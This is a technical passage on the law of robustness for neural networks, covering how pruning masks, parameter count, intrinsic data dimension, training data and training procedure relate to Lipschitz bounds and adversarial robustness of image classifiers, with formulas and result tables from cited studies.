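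After pruning, $s$ can include weights that no longer affect the output, such as the incoming weights of a neuron whose outgoing weights have all been removed. The law Shmalo proved for two-layer ReLU networks avoids this problem by counting distinct kinks in the function the network computes. But that count misses most of the effect of unstructured pruning, since a neuron with 10 of its 100 input weights left still produces a kink. If pruning leaves every neuron with a tenth of its input weights, the floor from the kink count doesn't change, while the floor from the sparse theorem rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$. If pruning removes nine neurons in ten instead, both floors rise by that factor.

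### Counting the information in a mask

The proof includes the factor $p^s$ to allow for masks selected using the training data. If someone fixes the mask before seeing the data, the proof needs a net for that mask only, and the term $s \log p$ disappears. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) proves a version of the law that covers both cases and everything in between.

They measure how much a mask $m$ depends on the training data $\mathcal{D}$ by the mutual information

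$$I(m; \mathcal{D}) = H(m) - H(m \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

Here $H(m)$ is the entropy of the mask, the uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(m \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the data. If there are 1,024 equally likely masks and the data determine which one results, the mutual information is 10 bits. A mask drawn at random without using the data has a mutual information of zero. The effective parameter count is

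$$p_{\mathrm{eff}} = I(m; \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}[s]\, \log_2(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon).$$

For the network $f$ that a given learning algorithm produces, fitting with margin $\varepsilon$ implies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1152\sqrt{c}} \sqrt{\frac{nd\,\delta}{p_{\mathrm{eff}} + \frac{\delta}{2}\log(4/\delta)}}.$$

As in Bubeck and Sellke's proof, a function that fits below the noise level has to correlate with the noise. In place of the union bound over all functions, Kumar and colleagues use a known inequality from information theory. If the choice of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ carries $I$ bits about the data, its correlation with the noise is at most of order

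$$L\sqrt{\frac{I}{\delta\, nd}},$$

apart from a term that does not depend on $I$. A fit needs a correlation of order $\varepsilon$, so $I$ must be at least of order $\delta\varepsilon^2 nd/L^2$.

The last step splits the information the whole network contains about the data into the information in the mask and the information the weights add once the mask is known. After the weights are rounded to a net, they can add at most the logarithm of the number of possible weight settings. Adding this bound to the mask's information gives $p_{\mathrm{eff}}$.

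The drawback of the method is the factor $\delta$ under the square root. Mutual information is an average, and an algorithm could record the whole training set in one run out of a hundred and ignore it in the rest. Its mutual information would be small, but it could fit the noise smoothly in that one run. To hold in 99 percent of cases, the floor therefore has to be a tenth of what the formula would give without $\delta$. Bubeck and Sellke's bound depends only logarithmically on $\delta$, and it covers all functions in the class at once.

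Kumar and colleagues point out that testing every mask on the data and keeping the best one makes the mask depend heavily on the data, which raises $I(m; \mathcal{D})$. Such a search therefore doesn't get around this version of the theorem either.

### Masks learned from data and masks fixed at initialisation

Kumar and colleagues wanted to explain why methods that prune a network before any training don't match the ordinary accuracy of the lottery-ticket procedure. That procedure finds sparse networks as accurate as the dense one, but it has to train the dense network first. According to a large comparison that Kumar and colleagues cite, the best-known methods that prune before training barely beat random pruning. Two of them, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients computed on the data at initialisation, yet do no better than SynFlow, which uses no data. The same pruning rules produce steadily better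 sparse networks as the dense network is trained for longer before pruning.

Kumar and colleagues argue that a mask chosen at initialisation holds almost no information about the data, so training with it amounts to training a much smaller network. A mask found by training holds a lot of this information, so two networks with the same number of surviving weights can have different capacities.

The size of this difference has a limit, because a mask can't hold more information than it takes to specify it. Let $q = s/p$ be the fraction of weights that survive. For a large network, the logarithm of the number of masks, divided by $s$, is close to

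$$\log_2 \frac1q + \frac{1-q}{q} \log_2 \frac{1}{1-q}$$

bits per surviving weight. At 95 percent sparsity this is $4.3 + 1.4 = 5.7$ bits, and at 99 percent it is $6.6 + 1.4 = 8.1$ bits. The cruder count $p^s$ amounts to 23.4 bits per surviving weight for a network of 11 million weights.

These figures should be compared with the $\log_2(1 + 60WJ/\varepsilon)$ bits that the theorem counts for each surviving weight. With Bubeck and Sellke's general bound on $J$, this is at least $18 \log_2 p \approx 421$ bits for a network with $p$ = 11 million weights and 18 layers. Their tighter bound applies if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. With a product of at most 10, weights between $-1$ and 1, inputs of length at most 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ and each weight reused at up to 1,024 positions in the image, it gives about 47 bits. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, it can't hold more than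 16. The table gives the most a mask can add as a percentage of each of these three per-weight figures.

| Sparsity | Most a mask can add per surviving weight | Relative to 16 bits | Relative to 47 bits | Relative to 421 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7 bits | 29% | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 5.7 bits | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| 99% | 8.1 bits | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 11.4 bits | 71% | 24% | 3% |

At 99 percent sparsity, a mask that the data determine completely raises the effective parameter count by at most half, which lowers the floor on the Lipschitz constant by 18 percent. With 47 bits per weight, the floor drops by 8 percent. Kumar and colleagues note that the ratio between the two counts grows without limit as sparsity approaches 100 percent. That is true if each surviving weight counts as a fixed number of bits, but the growth is only logarithmic, and their informal statement of the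 law omits logarithmic factors of the same kind. The theorem therefore allows for a difference between learned and fixed masks, but it doesn't show that this difference is large enough to explain the experimental results.

A mask can matter much more if the surviving weights can't be adjusted. Kumar and colleagues construct a network with one hidden layer and a vast number of neurons, whose weights are random and fixed. Training can only switch neurons on or off. The data are random points with random binary labels. With enough neurons, each training point nearly coincides with the weight vector of some neuron, which responds to that point and no other training point. Keeping only these neurons gives a smooth fit with $s = n$ surviving output weights, far below $nd$. The mask holds on the order of $d$ bits about each example, so the effective count is still of order $nd$, as the theorem requires.

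In general, a smooth fit with $s$ surviving weights, where $s$ is far smaller than $nd$, requires a dense network whose size is exponential in $nd/s$. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions and $s = n$, that size is again about $10^{43}$ if the constant in the exponent is 1. The count of $n$ also understates the size of the pruned network, because it leaves out the $d$ fixed input weights of every selected neuron.

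### Tests of memorisation and correlation with noise

Computing $I(m; \mathcal{D})$ isn't feasible for a network of realistic size, so Kumar and colleagues mostly measured substitutes. In one set of experiments, they pruned networks by different methods and recorded how much of a noisy training set each network could memorise. The smallest task had 30 random points in 30 dimensions with coin-toss labels, and they averaged the results over 250 networks and datasets. They counted a point as memorised if its loss was less than a tenth of the loss of a 50/50 guess, which means the network gave the right label a probability above 93 percent. They repeated the test with a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after adding heavy pixel noise, and with a four-layer convolutional network on a noisy version of CIFAR-10.

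On all three tasks, networks pruned by the lottery-ticket procedure memorised more than networks pruned at initialisation with the same number of surviving weights, as expected if their effective parameter count is higher. But the test measures what training achieves with a given mask, which can be less than the mask allows. A learned mask may be easier to train, or may distribute the surviving weights better among the layers, so the gap could appear even if all the masks had the same capacity.

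In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used a small network with random weights to label 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, then added noise with a variance of 1 to the labels. They trained a larger network on these labels, removed the smallest 20 percent of its weights, and repeated the cycle. At each stage, they measured the correlation between the network's output and the label noise. This correlation rose during training, dropped after each pruning step and rose again in the next round. The recovery began to fail after about nine rounds, when roughly a tenth of the weights remained. In separate runs without pruning, a higher learning rate made the correlation rise faster, and adding enough noise to the gradients eliminated the correlation.

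A high correlation shows that the network holds information about the data, but not whether that information is in the mask or the weights. Kumar and colleagues could compute the mask's share only for networks with 21 parameters and six training points. In those networks, pruning during or after training produced masks with more information than SNIP and GraSP did. But at high sparsity every method had caused layer collapse, so Kumar and colleagues place little confidence in the result. None of the experiments measured a Lipschitz constant or tested a network against adversarial attacks, so only the theorem supports the link from masks to robustness.

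### What falls below the threshold

No pruned network violates the law of robustness, because the law is a theorem. Any network that fits the noise has a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the law's lower bound. Pruning can leave fewer than $nd$ weights, and the network must then either have a large Lipschitz constant or leave the noise unfitted.

Pruning a large network takes it past two thresholds, and the law's main prediction is the order in which it reaches them. Suppose the network in the invented example starts with 10 million weights. The law permits a smooth fit until a million weights remain, or 90 percent sparsity. Between a million and 10,000 weights, the network may still have enough weights to fit all its labels, but the floor rises from 1 to 10. Fitting the labels becomes impossible only at about 10,000 weights, or 99.9 percent sparsity. As the network shrinks from a million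 weights to 10,000, the training error would not change, but the longest attack the network could be guaranteed to withstand would become ten times shorter.

As the parameter count falls by a factor of $d$, from $nd$ to $n$, the floor rises by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Robustness could therefore deteriorate long before fit in high dimensions, while in low dimensions the two would fail at similar parameter counts.

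Clean accuracy on test images may survive more pruning than the fit to the training set. It depends on the pattern that carries over to new images, which a network with fewer than $n$ weights can learn if the pattern is simple enough. Under the law, the network would then lose smoothness first, then the ability to memorise noisy labels, and finally clean accuracy. This assumes that the network fits noise to begin with.

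### CIFAR-10 with 11 million weights

A network of 11 million weights, about the size of the ResNet-18 that Piras and colleagues pruned, has 220 weights for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. It lies above the $nd$ threshold only if the effective dimension is less than 220.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates this dimension from the distances between images, and is the source of the figure of about 40 that Bubeck and Sellke cite for ImageNet. If the data fill $m$ dimensions evenly, the number of images within a distance $r$ of a given image grows like $r^m$, so the ratios between the distances to its neighbours depend on $m$. On a line, the tenth-nearest neighbour is typically about ten times as far away as the nearest, but in 25 dimensions it is only about 10 percent further away, because $10^{1/25} \approx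 1.10$. Let $r_{ij}$ be the distance from the $i$-th image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from $k$ neighbours is 1 divided by the average of $\ln(r_{ik}/r_{ij})$ over all images $i$ and $j$ from 1 to $k-1$.

For CIFAR-10, it gives 13, 21, 25 and 26 with 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. About 25 is a fair summary for the larger neighbourhoods, which puts $nd$ at 1.25 million parameters. Pruning crosses this threshold at 89 percent sparsity. The lowest estimate, 13, would move the crossing to 94 percent.

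The method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, but nobody knows whether this is true of photographs. Pope and colleagues tested it on images from a generator with only ten adjustable inputs and got estimates near 10. That is encouraging for low dimensions, but errors grow in higher ones. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports that distance-based methods tend to underestimate the dimension and angle-based methods to overestimate it. Variation in overall strength, such as differences in contrast between images, can cause further errors. In one of the paper's simulations with this kind of variation, a standard method that combines distances and angles estimated the dimension of 70-dimensional data as 22.8.

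*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, made with a newer method based on image-generating networks. Pope and colleagues had estimated 7 to 13 for MNIST as a whole. If their figure for CIFAR-10 were also too low, by a factor of ten, the threshold would be 12.5 million parameters, more than even the unpruned network has. The upper extreme, counting all 3,072 pixel values as dimensions, gives a threshold of 153.6 million, 14 times the size of the unpruned network.

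The table shows the simplified floor $\sqrt{nd/s}$ for both dimensions, with coin-toss labels, an exact fit, and all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Sparsity | Surviving weights $s$ | Floor with 25 dimensions | Floor with 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11,000,000 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| 89% | 1,210,000 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 95% | 550,000 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 99% | 110,000 | 3.4 | 37 |
| 99.5% | 55,000 | 4.8 | 53 |

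With 25 dimensions, the law adds nothing until about 89 percent sparsity, and then the floor roughly triples by 99 percent. With 3,072 dimensions, the dense network is already far below the threshold, with a floor of 3.7, so pruning never crosses it. Yet Piras and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 49.5 percent. If 3,072 is the right dimension, a network can evidently be far below the threshold and still have a good deal of robustness. This could be because the network does not fit the noise, or because the real constants make the floor much lower.

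The figure of 89 percent also understates the effect of the logarithms. With 16-bit weights, one can count the possible pruned networks directly and use the logarithm of that number in place of $s$. If the mask may depend on the data in any way, the crossing for 25 dimensions is then at about 73,000 surviving weights, or 99.3 percent sparsity. For 3,072 dimensions, the dense network is still just under the threshold, with a floor of 1.1. The law thus predicts that smoothness fails before fit, but not the sparsity at which a particular network will lose smoothness.

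### A gradual rise

The shape of the predicted decline depends much less on these unknowns. The floor is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so removing 99 percent of the weights raises it tenfold, whatever the dimension. With 16-bit weights, counting the most information a learned mask can add reduces that increase to about eightfold. Each halving of the number of surviving weights raises the floor by about 41 percent, with no abrupt change as that number passes $nd$.

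This gradual change can look abrupt on a graph. As long as the network can still fit its data, the floor roughly triples between 0 and 90 percent sparsity, again between 90 and 99 percent, and again between 99 and 99.9 percent. On an axis marked in percentages, the last two increases take up only a tenth of the width, so the curve seems to turn sharply upwards. On a logarithmic scale of surviving weights, the rise looks gradual. The "dramatic drops" in robustness that Feng and colleagues report at extreme sparsity support a separate cause only if they remain steep on a logarithmic scale.

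Even then, robust accuracy could fall faster than the floor rises, because it counts only the images that are farther than a fixed budget from the decision boundary. If every image were between 1 and 1.4 budgets away, shrinking all the distances by a factor of 1.41 would take robust accuracy from 100 percent to zero. Halving the number of weights could do this if the distances shrank in proportion to the rise in the floor. If the distances were widely spread, the same shrinkage would bring only some of the images within the budget. The theorem doesn't determine how the distances are spread, and it doesn't distinguish between two networks with the same $s$. It therefore can't explain why the pruning methods HARP and PwoA ended with such different robust accuracy at 99 percent sparsity.

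The law applies only if the network fits the noise in its labels, and a network with fewer than about $n$ surviving weights may be unable to fit arbitrary labels. For CIFAR-10 this threshold is 50,000 weights, or 99.5 percent sparsity, where the floor is about 5 with 25 dimensions and 55 with 3,072. If a smaller network doesn't fit the noise, the law sets no floor, and the network could be smoother than it was at lower sparsity, or steep for some other reason. The threshold of $n$ weights is also only approximate. Storing 50,000 coin-toss labels takes 50,000 bits, which can be held by about 1,700 weights of 16 bits each, together with a freely chosen mask. That minimum comes from counting bits alone, and training may need far more weights.

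Adversarial training can make a pruned network fail with more weights remaining, because the network has to label every perturbed version of each training image correctly. Its error on even the unperturbed images may no longer fall below the noise level while it still has many more than $n$ weights. For such a network, robust accuracy on the training images is a more direct sign of a shortage of parameters than the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant.

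## Experiments on the size of adversarially trained networks

The proofs don't show whether size limits the robustness of the networks people train in practice. Experiments can test this by training dense networks of several sizes against the same attack and comparing their robust accuracy.

### The first capacity experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought adversarial training to ImageNet. They used Inception v3, a standard convolutional network, and multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. This multiplies the number of weights by roughly 0.25 to 4, because each layer's weights connect its filters to those of the previous layer. Larger networks have higher clean accuracy, so Kurakin et al. measured robustness as robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

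This ratio rose steadily with size under adversarial training, approaching 1 in the largest networks, but peaked at an intermediate size under ordinary training. Making the network deeper by two blocks of layers also raised robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 from 73.5 to 75.4 percent, and clean accuracy from 77.6 to 78.1 percent.

All of these figures are for a single-step attack. Against a multi-step attack of size 4/255, the standard-sized network's robust accuracy was 7.5 percent, compared with 74.0 percent against the single-step attack. Larger networks usually did better against multi-step attacks too, but none came close to a ratio of 1. Training on multi-step attacks didn't help, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that robustness to them might require much larger networks.

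A year later, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller images when the network was large enough. Their smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer, and they repeatedly doubled all three numbers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Small networks trained against this attack gave every image the same label.

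The training loss explains why training can produce such a useless classifier. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10 percent has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on every image, attacked or not. Suppose another network, under attack, still gives the right digit a probability of 100 percent on 40 percent of images, but on the rest the attacker drives that probability down to 1 percent. Its average loss is $0.6 \times \ln 100 \approx 2.8$, which is higher. A network that can neither resist the attack on most images nor become less confident about them gets a lower loss by ignoring its input.

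The networks' loss on attacked training examples fell as they grew, which is more direct evidence of a capacity limit than test accuracy is. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights. The wider version reached 45.8 percent robust accuracy.

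### The MNIST curve and the law of robustness

Nearly all the weights in the MNIST networks connect to the hidden layer. If the convolutions preserve the image size, two rounds of pooling reduce the image from 28 by 28 pixels to 7 by 7. Each of the 64 hidden units in the smallest network then receives $4 \times 49 = 196$ values, for a total of 12,544 weights. Doubling both the filters and the hidden units multiplies this number by four, so the larger networks have about 50,000, 200,000, 800,000 and 3.2 million.

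Bubeck and Sellke compared the jump to about 90 percent robust accuracy, near 200,000 parameters, with a predicted threshold of 1 to 10 million. Neighbouring networks differ fourfold in size, so the jump's position is known only to within about a factor of four. The later rise to 95 percent, near 3 million parameters, also depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' final MNIST network, which has the same layer sizes as the network with 3.2 million weights, scored 93.2 percent against an attack with 40 steps and one starting point, but 89.3 percent against an attack with 100 steps and 20 starting points.

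The comparison relies on the assumptions above about effective dimension, $\ell_\infty$ attacks, test accuracy and the noise level. The noise level alone can change the prediction by more than a factor of ten. Bubeck and Sellke equate it with the ordinary test error, which is a couple of percent on MNIST. If 2 percent of $\pm 1$ labels were flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ would be about 0.08, and the minimum number of parameters for an exact fit with Lipschitz constant 1 would be $\sigma^2 nd$, or roughly 70,000 to 700,000. That range contains the observed jump, but the constants can vary so much that a match is easy to get.

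A more serious difficulty is that the law requires a small network to be steep only if it fits its data, and the networks below the jump didn't fit theirs. A network that doesn't fit its data can be perfectly smooth, for example by computing a constant function. The jump marks the size at which adversarial training begins to work. Below it, a robust set of weights may not exist, or training may fail to find one, and the curve doesn't distinguish these cases. The slower rise from 90 to 95 percent looks more like the gradual improvement that the law allows.

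### The forecast for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke's forecast of at least 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet is based on all 14 million images. Most robust ImageNet networks are trained on ImageNet-1K, a subset of 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, for which the same calculation gives about 1 to 10 billion parameters.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They adversarially trained vision transformers with up to 1.013 billion parameters on about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them together. The largest network, ViT-g, reached 83.9 percent clean accuracy and 71.0 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier network, Swin-L, had 197 million parameters and reached 78.9 percent clean and 59.6 percent robust accuracy. The gap between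 clean and robust accuracy shrank from 19 points to 13.

Much recent research still uses the smaller networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers in its main experiments, including Swin-L and the similarly sized ConvNeXt-L. Even ViT-g has only a tenth as many parameters as the low end of the original forecast, so its results can't show whether robustness would improve sharply beyond that point.

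Robust accuracy can rise while a network falls further below the $nd$ threshold. With the estimate of 40 effective dimensions, the threshold for ImageNet-1K is about 51 million parameters, and Swin-L has nearly four times that many. For 1.3 billion images the threshold is 52 billion, and ViT-g has about a fiftieth of that. The likely reason robust accuracy still rises is that ViT-g doesn't memorise the noise in its training set, in which case the law sets no lower bound on its Lipschitz constant.

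Wang and colleagues also varied size and data separately. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack for three transformers, from smallest to largest: ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H. The third column counts repeated images each time they appear.

| Network | Training data | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 73.4% | 53.0% |
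| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 0.29 billion | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | with 13 million more images | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | with 13 million more images | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | with 13 million more images | 0.83 billion | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | with 400 million web images | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | with 1.3 billion web images | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

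On ImageNet-1K, replacing ViT-L with ViT-H raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. If too few parameters were the main obstacle to robustness, robust accuracy should have risen more than clean accuracy. With more images and longer training, the same replacement added 2.2 points of robust accuracy. A larger network seems to help only to the extent that there is enough data to train it. Training ViT-L on 400 million web images instead of ImageNet-1K gained 7.2 points but took five times as much computation.

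### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Scaling studies fit a formula to many training runs to predict how larger ones would perform. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted one to pretrained image networks and reports that the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Its attacks included random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much easier to withstand than perturbations optimised against the network. The networks also differed in more than size.

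For adversarial training itself, Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They used networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and 5 to 100 million artificial images from generative models. For artificial images as good as real ones, their fitted formula for the test loss with $p$ parameters and $n$ images is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{6.69}{p^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{n^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

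The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, and robust accuracy is about $1.26 - 0.75 \times \text{loss}$. Halving the part of the loss that depends on network size takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the part that depends on the amount of data takes 20 times as many images. With unlimited parameters and images, the loss would still be 0.48, so the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy is about 90 percent. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, leaves a loss of 0.52, or about 87 percent robust accuracy by the same conversion.

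The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues had 366 million parameters, processed 500 million images and reached 73.71 percent under AutoAttack. With the image quality of their best generator, the formula gives almost the same figure, and each term can be converted into the robust accuracy it costs:

| Source of the remaining error | Cost in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limited number of parameters | 4.4 points |
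| Limited number of images | 5.6 points |
| Imperfect artificial images | 6.1 points |
| Error that remains with unlimited size and perfect data | 10.2 points |

So an infinitely large network would gain only about 4 points if nothing else changed. A network with 6 million parameters loses about 12 points because of its limited size. The formula may understate the effect of limited size on small networks, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it without networks of fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million high-quality images. They excluded these runs because small networks underfitted the large datasets and did worse than the formula predicts, as they would if they lacked capacity.

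Pruned networks are far smaller than any used to fit the formula. Extrapolated to them, the formula predicts that cutting a dense network from 11 million weights to 110,000 lowers robust accuracy by about 21 points. PwoA lost about that much at 99 percent sparsity, but HARP lost only 4 points, so the extrapolation does not reliably predict how much robust accuracy a network must lose when pruned.

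Most of these runs used each image only once, so the network had little chance to memorise individual noisy labels. The law of robustness therefore can't explain why size helped. More plausibly, size helped because a robust classifier is a complicated function even without noise, and larger networks approximate it better. The improvement is also smooth in $p$, with no sign of a threshold in the range tested.

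Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of training images. With perfect images, the number of parameters should grow as the 0.48th power of computation and the number of images as the 0.52nd power. By this standard, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters and more training images beat it by about a percentage point with the same computation. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching the estimated human score of 90 percent would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024.

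In an earlier study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training data included a million artificial images. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation grew like computation to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.02. The loss function and the averaging of weights during training made a large difference when no artificial images were used. Adding the images made these choices matter less and the number of parameters matter more, as one would expect if the original dataset had been too small to show the benefit of larger networks.

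### Data and training in place of size

More data can't compensate indefinitely for a network that is too small. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes it possible to prove that no attack within a given budget succeeds on a particular image. Training on additional artificial images improved the networks' proven robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the gains eventually faded when the networks stayed the same size. Because these networks can't become steeper, a shortage of parameters can only lead to a worse fit. The result is consistent with the idea that fitting data smoothly takes many parameters, although a limit of the training method could also explain it.

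Changing how a network is trained can improve its robustness more than enlarging it has so far. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ViT-B on ImageNet from 28.8 to 34.6 percent by changing the training procedure, with ten passes through the data. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a ViT-B of 87 million parameters reached 53.5 percent after about 300 passes, a gain of about 25 points over the original 28.8 with no additional parameters. Moving from that ViT-B to a ViT-g, which has 12 times as many parameters and was trained on a thousand times as many images, added 17.5 points.

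Two pairs of networks in the same comparison isolate the effect of size better, because the networks in each pair had the same training data, number of passes and attack steps. Enlarging Swin from 88 to 197 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 56.2 to 59.6 percent and clean accuracy from 76.2 to 78.9 percent. Enlarging ConvNeXt from 89 to 198 million raised robust accuracy from 55.8 to 58.5 percent and clean accuracy from 76.0 to 78.0 percent. In both pairs, robust accuracy rose 0.7 points more than clean accuracy. The capacity explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but one this small is weak support for it.

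Architecture can outweigh the parameter count altogether. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), four networks trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet came out in exactly the reverse order of size at the largest perturbation tested:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 25.0 million | 76.3% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 69.9% | 47.5% |
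| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 69.2% | 46.6% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 66.5% | 45.8% |

*EasyRobust* (2025) found that a small vision transformer was 4.3 points more robust on ImageNet than a ResNet-50 of equal size. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* reports that even minor changes significantly affect robustness, such as using a few convolutions in place of the layer that first cuts the image into patches. Comparisons between different architectures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of capacity unless the difference in size is very large.

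### Wider networks can be less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify an image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change the predicted class. They defined perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the prediction is right. A network that always gives the same answer therefore has a perturbation stability of 100 percent.

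Adversarial training can weight the two requirements differently. A general form of its loss on one example is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any increase in the loss under attack. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ equals 1 in Mądry and colleagues' version, and is unrelated to the ratio $\lambda$ in robust memorisation. Wu, Chen and colleagues mainly used TRADES, a popular method that instead penalises the change in the network's output under attack, usually with $\lambda = 6$. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 1, 5 and 10 times its basic width, and tested it with a 20-step attack of size 8/255.

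| Width | Stability, $\lambda = 6$ | Robust accuracy, $\lambda = 6$ | Best $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy, best $\lambda$ | Stability, best $\lambda$ | Robust accuracy, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3% | 47.8% | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 54.5% | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 54.2% | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At $\lambda = 6$, wider networks were less stable, and the widest was slightly less robust than the medium-width one. Researchers had often tuned $\lambda$ on a small network and reused it on large ones, which puts the large ones at a disadvantage. With $\lambda$ tuned separately for each width, the widest network was the most robust.

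With TRADES, the tuned networks all had a stability of about 72 percent, so the whole gain in robust accuracy from extra width came with higher clean accuracy. This fits the idea that a function that is both stable and accurate is harder to represent. Under Mądry and colleagues' loss with tuned $\lambda$, stability fell from 70.3 to 65.7 percent between the narrowest and the widest network, while robust accuracy still rose from 49.2 to 55.8 percent. The benefit of width also diminished quickly. With TRADES, the first fivefold widening added 7.6 points of robust accuracy, and the next doubling added only 0.8.

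Wu, Chen and colleagues explained the loss of stability with an upper bound on how steep the loss function is near an input. For a network of width $m$ with $H$ layers, whose weights stay close to their initial values, the bound grows like $\sqrt{mH}$. This is consistent with the law of robustness, in which the bound falls as networks grow, because the law gives a lower bound that holds for every setting of the weights. An upper bound that rises with width allows wide networks to be steeper but doesn't show that they are. The evidence for that comes from the group's measurements, in which the largest gradient found during the attack steps was generally higher in wider networks. In the experiments of *The Price of Robustness*, by contrast, the average distance to the decision boundary grew with width.

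The gains from tuning also persisted under AutoAttack. Adjusting $\lambda$ automatically raised the accuracy of a 34-layer network of width 10 from 53.1 to 54.7 percent. A 28-layer network of the same width trained with additional unlabelled images reached 60.0 percent, and doubling its width raised this to 61.8 percent.

### Attacks that make wide networks look robust

Part of the apparent benefit of width in some experiments comes from attacks that fail for numerical reasons. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, compared small CIFAR-10 convolutional networks whose widths differed by a factor of 16. Under a standard multi-step attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0, the widest network's robust accuracy was 10.14 points higher than the narrowest one's. Correcting the attack reduced the difference to 0.41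 points.

The main problem was that a very confident network has a loss of almost exactly zero on images it classifies correctly. The gradient of the loss is then zero or dominated by rounding errors, so an attacker who follows it can't tell which way to move. Lee and Chandrakasan avoided this by computing the gradient for the second most likely class instead of the true one. They also replaced ReLU and pooling operations with smooth approximations when computing gradients, because a perturbation can switch neurons on or off and make the original gradient misleading.

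These networks had ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and no adversarial training. The artefact therefore casts doubt on claims that width alone makes ordinary networks robust, such as Mądry and colleagues' observation that larger networks with ordinary training resist one-step attacks better. It casts much less doubt on results for adversarially trained networks. In a separate test with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, Lee and Chandrakasan's corrections lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 65.58 to 64.82 percent under a multi-step attack. A network of the same architecture with ordinary training dropped from 21.90 to 5.94 percent under a one-step attack.

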